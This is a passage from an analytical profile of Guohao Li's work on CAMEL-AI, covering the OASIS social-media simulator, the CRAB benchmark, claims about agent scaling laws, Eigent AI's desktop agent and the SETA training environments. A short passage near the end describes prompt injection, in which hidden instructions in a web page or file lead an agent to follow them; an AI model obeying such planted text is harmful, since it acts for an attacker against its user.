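Here $u$ and $d$ are the numbers of upvotes and downvotes, $t$ is the time of posting in seconds and $t_0$ is a fixed starting date. Because of the logarithm, having ten times as many net upvotes raises a post's score as much as being posted 45,000 seconds, or 12.5 hours, later. A post with 100 net upvotes therefore ranks level with one that has 10 and was posted 12.5 hours later.

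Each agent has a profile, a memory and up to 21 possible actions, such as reposting, following someone or doing nothing. It also has a set probability of being active in each hour of the day. When the simulator activates an agent, a language model reads the recommended posts and selects an action, and the result goes back into the database for other agents to see.

To test the simulator, the team replayed 198 real cases of posts spreading on Twitter, each involving 100 to 700 users. The simulated curves for how many people a post reached, and how widely and deeply it spread, had an average error of about 30 per cent. The simulated chains of reposts were shorter than the real ones. On Reddit, the agents followed the crowd more than people do. When a comment started with one dislike, agents tended to add dislikes or withhold likes, whereas human readers tended to raise its score.

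The million-agent run used 24 high-end graphics processors for up to a week. It compared the spread of four true news stories with that of four invented ones, and the invented ones prompted more posts. This is weak evidence about real misinformation because there were only four pairs and no human data for comparison.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that not all of OASIS's agents are active all the time. In the million-agent run, each ordinary user had a 1 per cent chance of being active at each of 60 steps, so about 10,000 were active at once. The chance that a given user was never active is $0.99^{60}$, or about 55 per cent, so more than half of the agents probably did nothing. This is realistic in one way, since many people on social networks seldom post. But because so few agents were active at once and the comparisons with real people involved 3,600 agents at most,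 the run is better evidence of good engineering than of an accurate model of a large society.

### One agent or several across two devices

*CRAB* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 120 practical tasks that use a Linux desktop, an Android phone or, in 18 cases, both. The agents see screenshots and act by clicking, tapping and typing.

Most earlier benchmarks recorded only whether an agent finished a task. An agent that downloaded an app but failed to install it would score the same as one that never found the app. CRAB divides each task into checkpoints and links them in a graph that shows the order they must follow. After every action, a program checks whether the agent has reached the next available checkpoints. It looks at the state of the device, such as whether a file now contains the right text, so the agent can reach a checkpoint in any way. The completion ratio is the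 share of checkpoints reached, so an agent that reaches three of four scores 75 per cent even though it hasn't finished the task.

The team also compared a single agent with two ways of dividing the work among several. In one, a main agent looked at the screen and planned while a second agent turned its instructions into actions without seeing the screen. In the other, a main agent directed a separate agent for each device.

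| Model and arrangement | Tasks completed | Completion ratio |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, single agent | 14.17% | 38.01% |
| GPT-4o, planner and executor | 15.00% | 34.00% |
| GPT-4o, one agent per device | 14.17% | 33.34% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, single agent | 9.17% | 33.35% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, planner and executor | 13.33% | 33.48% |
| Humans | 75.00% | 85.10% |

The models date from 2024, so these scores are now of historical interest, but the comparison between arrangements is still useful. Xu and colleagues write that multi-agent arrangements did slightly worse with every model, and they concluded from the message logs that information got lost between agents. Their results are more mixed. With GPT-4 Turbo, the pair finished 16 tasks and the single agent 11; with GPT-4o, the pair finished 18 and the single agent 17. The pair's completion ratios were lower for three of the four models tested in both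 arrangements. Notably for a group that had committed so heavily to multi-agent systems, dividing the work brought no clear benefit overall.

### The scaling laws of agents

In a mission statement on 3 October 2024, CAMEL-AI (2024) set out its guiding belief that if artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI with the full range of human abilities, exists, it must be a multi-agent system.

The organisation gives five reasons. Intelligence comes from diversity, as Minsky argued. Several agents can divide a large problem into manageable parts. Human society is a multi-agent system, so copying its structure brings in ways of solving problems that already work. Many real problems involve incomplete information spread among different parties. Finally, using many agents is an orderly way to apply more computation to a task, by dividing the work or searching in parallel.

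These are good reasons to expect multi-agent systems to be useful, especially where the parties hold separate information, as in a negotiation, but they are far from showing that AGI must take this form. A single agent can also break a problem into parts and solve them in turn, and many copies of one model provide little diversity. People may work in groups partly because one brain can't hold everything a society knows, and a language model is less limited in that way.

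Li himself had been more tentative in public. In his 2023 NeurIPS slides, he described the emergence of new abilities in models as the past and their emergence in agents as the future, but he wrote "The next scaling laws?" as a question. The podcast notes describe his start-up as a way to continue the search.

The phrase refers to a finding about training language models. Their error falls in a regular way as developers add weights, data or computation, approximately as

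$$L = aN^{-b}$$

where $L$ is the error, $N$ is the amount of the resource, and $a$ and $b$ are constants found by experiment. If $b$ were 0.1, ten times the resource would cut the error by about 21 per cent. Such a law is valuable because developers can measure small models and predict how well a large one will do before paying for it.

CAMEL-AI proposed three dimensions along which agents might improve in a similar way: their number, their environments and their memory. A later version of the statement replaced memory with "evolution", meaning that agents improve through experience, by building up memories or by reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Its three-dimensional chart, titled "The Scaling Law of Agents", is an illustration and does not plot measurements. Neither version contains an equation, a unit for measuring environments or a testable prediction. CAMEL-AI has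 published a hypothesis and a research programme, and acknowledges that it is far from its goal.

OASIS offers a little evidence on the effect of the number of agents. Yang and colleagues asked the same 196 simulated users for advice in groups of 196, 10,196 and 100,196. The advice was more varied in the group of 10,196 than in the group of 196, and a language model judged it more helpful with each increase in size. Three group sizes can show a trend but are too few to establish a general rule, and the improvement on one invented dilemma may not carry over to other tasks.

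Independent researchers have since tested the question more directly. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, in 260 combinations of model, design and task. The researchers gave every design the same tools, prompts and computing budget, a control that the original CAMEL evaluation lacked.

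The effect depended heavily on the task. On financial analysis, which divides easily into parts, a team with a central coordinator scored 80.8 per cent higher than a single agent. On a planning task where each step depends on the last, every multi-agent design scored 39 to 70 per cent lower than a single agent. These are relative changes, so a 70 per cent fall would take a score of 50 down to 15. Extra agents also tended to lower scores once a single agent could solve more than about 45 per cent of a task set. If this holds, better models will make teams unnecessary for many of today's tasks, though teams may still help with harder ones.

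Kim and colleagues attribute the losses partly to the fixed budget, which leaves each agent less to work with, and partly to the detail lost when agents summarise what they know for one another. Spending more can avoid only the first problem. The team's formula for predicting performance explained about 37 per cent of the variation in scores. It picked the best design for 87 per cent of the combinations held back for testing, so it is a useful guide to choosing a design, but it is much less precise than the scaling laws for training. The study mostly varied how agents were organised rather than how many there were.

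*Scaling Multi-Agent Intelligence with Substrate-Centric Coordination* (2026) covers larger numbers of agents and is more favourable to CAMEL-AI's idea. In its system, ScaleMAS, agents publish findings in a shared datastore and build on what others have left there, without being assigned jobs or waiting for one another. Performance kept improving up to 128 agents, while the systems used for comparison showed shrinking or negative returns, which the paper attributes to the amount their agents had to read. If every agent talks to every other, 8 agents form 28 pairs and 128 form 8,128, so communication can easily crowd out the work. Seven working agents scored 19.4 per cent with or without an added agent that failed at every step.

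Together, these studies are evidence against a general law that more agents bring more capability. It seems more plausible that adding agents helps if the task can be divided and the agents can share results with little overhead. Finding those conditions would still be worthwhile, but it would do little to support the claim that AGI must be a multi-agent system.

The studies leave the other two dimensions largely untested, and CAMEL-AI has partly shifted its attention to them. Its Loong project generates long chains of reasoning and verifies them with automatic checkers. Li displays Loong on his GitHub profile, though this doesn't show how much of it is his own work. The idea that agents need more and better environments also has support well beyond CAMEL-AI. It was the theme of *Scaling Environments for Agents (SEA)*, a NeurIPS workshop in December 2025 that described environments as the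 "data" from which agents learn.

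## Eigent AI: the company, its software and Li's present roles

Li founded Eigent AI to build products from CAMEL's research. The UK company register (Companies House, *Company Overview for EIGENT UK LTD (15147455)*) lists its business as information technology consultancy and its incorporation date as 19 September 2023, six months after the first release of CAMEL's code.

### The company and the community

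CorpSignals' *Eigent Uk Ltd*, an unofficial copy of register data, lists one unnamed director and two employees. Its summary says no shareholder owns 25 per cent or more. But the filings on the same page include a notice that Li has been a "person with significant control" since the day of incorporation. In UK law this usually means holding more than a quarter of the shares or votes, or having the power to appoint most of the directors. Another notice removes a separate company, Eigent Ltd, from the same role on the same day. The two notices look like a correction to the original entry, and the filings are better evidence than the summary.

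The UK company is tiny, with current assets of £49,992 in its last reported accounts. Those accounts probably don't cover the whole operation, since four people, including Li, listed Eigent AI as an affiliation on a July 2026 paper. A search found no reliable reports of outside investment in Eigent AI, only results about an unrelated start-up called Eigen.

In 2025, Eigent called itself a UK research organisation that had emerged from CAMEL. It was planning a system of specialised agents for software development, theorem proving and filmmaking, connected in a "latent graph", an idea that recalls Li's doctoral work on graph learning. Eigent's careers page describes CAMEL-AI as the company's main project and the product it is developing as an open-source desktop agent. CAMEL-AI's blog post about the community's mission, *Scaling Environments for Agents*, has an Eigent AI copyright notice in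 its footer.

Eigent AI is in practice the company behind CAMEL-AI, although CAMEL-AI presents itself as a community. Volunteers who improve the CAMEL framework also improve Eigent's product, and the company has a reason to keep maintaining the framework. The open licence lets competitors use the same code, so Eigent has to earn money in other ways. The desktop software is free, but Eigent sells a hosted version by subscription and offers organisations extras such as single sign-on and custom development.

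### OWL and the division of a task

The product builds on OWL, a 2025 research project whose full name on GitHub is *Optimized Workforce Learning for General Multi-Agent Assistance in Real-World Task Automation*. "Workforce" is CAMEL's system for dividing a task among agents. A root node splits the task and coordinates the work, and worker nodes carry out the parts. Tasks travel through a shared channel, so one worker can start before another finishes, whereas in role-playing two agents took turns.

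Eigent comes with four kinds of worker. A developer agent writes and runs code, a browser agent searches the web, a document agent creates and manages files, and a multimodal agent processes images and audio. In one of the company's examples, an electric skateboard maker wants to know whether to enter the German market. The agents must research German road law, profile likely customers, calculate a retail price from a cost file on the user's computer, and write a final report.

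Suppose the law takes 10 minutes, the customer profile 8, the price 6 and the report 5. One agent working through the list needs 29 minutes. Three agents doing the first three parts at once need 10, and the report brings the total to 15. This saves time but not money, because the models still do all the work and coordinating them adds more. The parts also aren't fully independent, since the retail price depends on customs duties that another agent may still be looking up.

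OWL drew attention mainly for its rank on GAIA, a benchmark of 466 questions that require an assistant to reason, browse and use tools. Each question has one short answer, so a program can mark the responses. One question is how many patients enrolled in a particular clinical trial, according to a US government website.

Writing on Hacker News as lightaime, Li said in July 2025 that OWL had ranked first on GAIA that March. He added that the team had not yet tested Eigent, the new desktop application, but would do so in the coming weeks. In its documentation, Eigent makes the narrower claim "Previously #1 opensource project on GAIA", without mentioning OWL. The narrower claim is safer because Li's comment didn't give OWL's score and commercial systems were already strong. Steel.dev, which compiles benchmark results, lists 67.36 per cent for Deep Research, a research agent that OpenAI had launched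 in February 2025.

Scores have since risen so far that the ranking is mainly of historical interest. An entry dated 3 June 2026 on the official leaderboard reached 93.36 per cent, and GAIA's organisers have closed the leaderboard for the public validation questions because it was no longer informative. Most of the top systems combine several models from different companies. This lends some support to Li's belief in multi-agent systems, though the leaderboard doesn't compare them with a single agent on the same budget.

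### The desktop application

Li, posting as lightaime, announced the Eigent application on Hacker News around 30 July 2025. He wrote that users can build teams of agents that work in parallel, on their own computers or in the cloud. The agents have access to more than 200 tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to other software. Users can supply their own key for a commercial model or run a local model that can call tools.

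Li promised that data would stay on the user's computer unless the user chose to share it. That is true of a fully local installation with a local model. But a user who connects Eigent to a commercial model through a personal key sends that model's provider whatever the agents need it to read, and the quick-start version connects to Eigent's own cloud service. The company's documentation obscures this difference by suggesting that either personal keys or local models will keep sensitive information within the user's environment.

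If a task gets stuck or an agent is uncertain, the application asks a person for help. CAMEL's original experiments had removed the person who kept prompting the model, and Eigent brings a person back in when the system runs into difficulty. This safeguard works only if the system detects the difficulty, so an agent that is wrong but confident won't trigger a request for help.

When a reader asked how Eigent differed from Manus, a commercial agent, Li replied that Eigent could operate local files and run tasks in parallel, while Manus worked through them one by one "as far as I know". By April 2026 Steel.dev was describing Manus as a multi-agent system with parallel tool use, so any advantage Eigent had in running tasks in parallel did not last. Another reader asked how Eigent decides how many workers to use, since more workers make a task more expensive. One reader noticed that almost all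 the praise came from accounts with a reputation score of 1, so the thread is poor evidence of demand for the product.

### Competition from Claude Cowork

In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Cowork, an agent for non-programmers that reads, edits and creates files on a user's computer. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent*, reported that Anthropic had built Cowork in about a week and a half, largely with its own coding agent. Start-up founders worried that large AI companies would bundle such abilities into their main products. Nolan doesn't mention Eigent, whose product overlapped almost completely with Cowork.

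Eigent responded by comparing itself to Cowork by name. Around 19 January, camelaiorg introduced it in a Show HN post on Hacker News as "the open source alternative of Cowork". By April, Li's GitHub profile called it a "Local and Free Alternative to Claude Cowork", and by August Eigent had added Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to the comparison. The list of technologies in the 2026 documentation matches the one from the launch, so the presentation seems to have changed more than the design. "Open-source Cowork" is easier to understand than "multi-agent workforce". The project's GitHub stars rose from 13,600 in April to 15,100 in August.

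In *Eigent vs Claude Cowork*, Lai (2026) argues for Eigent on the grounds that Cowork uses only Anthropic's models and servers, while Eigent's users can choose a model, change the code and run everything themselves. Lai concedes that Cowork is more polished and easier to start using. Although the article is marketing, these differences are real and matter to organisations that can't send files to an outside company. Lai's argument that a team of agents copes better with complex work is weaker, because he gives no test results and the losses that Kim and colleagues measured on step-by-step planning are evidence against it.

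Eigent has since hedged by offering a single-agent mode, which its documentation listed alongside Workforce by June 2026. This is sensible for users, and notable for a company whose founder's community holds that general intelligence must be a multi-agent system.

The January post, which came from CAMEL-AI's account rather than Li's and doesn't show who wrote it, also describes the team's engineering difficulties. According to the post, getting the software to run on people's computers was harder than designing the agents. Eigent installs Python and TypeScript components when a user first opens it, and these have to work with different operating systems, versions and download servers. The team was considering running everything inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and asked whether this could work on both macOS and Windows. A reader warned that it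 might slow the software down. Running locally distinguishes Eigent but also makes it hard to build, because the developers of a cloud service control its machines and so avoid most of these problems.

Running Eigent locally doesn't remove the main security risk either. Its agents read web pages and files, which exposes them to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or file and the agent follows them. Anthropic warned Cowork's users about the same risk.

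### Building environments to train agents

The desktop product competes with products from much larger companies. Li's recent research has concentrated on environments, the software settings in which agents act and get feedback. CAMEL-AI argues that agents guided by prompts often fail in unforeseen situations and should be trained with reinforcement learning instead. This is quite a change for a group that became known for carefully written prompts. The research on environments may also help the business, since CAMEL-AI's website lists "Environments for Agents" as a product alongside the desktop application.

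The largest result so far is SETA, a collection of tasks for agents that work by typing commands into a terminal. Shen, Rainton and colleagues released the first 400 tasks in *SETA* in January 2026. *SETA* by Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), with Li as last author, expanded the collection to 4,567 tasks by July. One task began as a question about converting text into a date in Java, posted on Stack Overflow, a site where programmers help one another. A model turned the question into a broken program that crashes on the dates in a log file and gets the months wrong. The agent has to fix the program so that it produces correct monthly counts.

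Each environment comes with tests that check the agent's work. The tests must all fail before any work is done, and a reference solution must pass them all. These checks can miss a test that requires something missing from the instructions, because the same agent wrote the solution and the tests and may have made the same assumption in both. If every attempt at a task fails, another agent therefore examines the logs to decide whether the task is hard or faulty. It rejected 94 tasks, about 2 per cent.

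The team also adjusts task difficulty to the model it is training. The training method, GRPO, has the model attempt a task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all attempts score the same, the model learns nothing from the task. SETA therefore makes harder versions of tasks that the model usually solves and easier versions of those it can only partly solve. The changes had the intended effect on 77 per cent of the simplified tasks and 60 per cent of those meant to be harder.

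Partial credit helps for the same reason. The reward is

$$r = \frac{\text{tests passed}}{\text{total tests}} + 0.2 \times [\text{all tests passed}]$$

where the bracket equals 1 if the agent passes every test and 0 otherwise. Suppose four attempts at a task with eight tests pass 2, 4, 4 and 6 of them. An all-or-nothing reward gives each attempt 0. With partial credit they earn 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, so the model can learn from the best attempt. A complete solution earns 1.2. The change raised the share of tasks with useful differences between attempts from 49 to 86 per cent.

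The team trained two models and tested them on Terminal-Bench, a separate set of terminal tasks.

| Model and test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Terminal-Bench 1.0 | 7.8% | 17.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 3.1% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 40.0% | 43.0% |

Qwen3-8B, a small model, clearly improved. The 12 per cent that Shen and colleagues report in the abstract is from the best run, while the table gives the average of eight runs. They call the result the best reported for a model of this size trained by reinforcement learning. A model of the same size that learned from over 254,000 worked examples scored 13.0 per cent. The much stronger DeepSeek model gained 3 points, only slightly more than the reported variation of 2.5 points, so this is weak evidence that the environments help more capable models.

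Because of limited computing power, the team trained on only 560 environments, about 12 per cent of the collection. The main experiments didn't vary that number, so they show that such environments are useful for training, but not how performance grows as more are added, which a scaling law would have to describe. Shen and colleagues also acknowledge that better terminal agents could help people break into computer systems.

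Eigent's *Toolathlon-GYM* (2026), which lists Li as one of four authors, presents 503 office tasks for AI agents, such as finding an online shop's ten best customers, listing them in a spreadsheet and sending each a personal thank-you email. The agents work with simulated services and a local database, which makes experiments easier to repeat but leaves out the outages and unexpected changes of real office software.

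The project takes its task format and evaluation system from an earlier benchmark by a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. Eigent describes its version as substantially larger and more diverse in tools than earlier datasets. The claim about tool diversity is doubtful, since *The Tool Decathlon*, the paper on the original benchmark, reports 32 applications and 604 tools, while Eigent's version has 25 tool servers.

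### Present roles

In November 2026, CAMEL-AI listed Li as founder and chief executive of both CAMEL-AI and Eigent AI. In December 2026, the Torr Vision Group listed him among its associate members as "Founder of Exient AI", almost certainly a misspelling of Eigent, the name in the company's own records. Li's academic ties remain active, since Torr and Ghanem both co-authored the July 2026 SETA paper.
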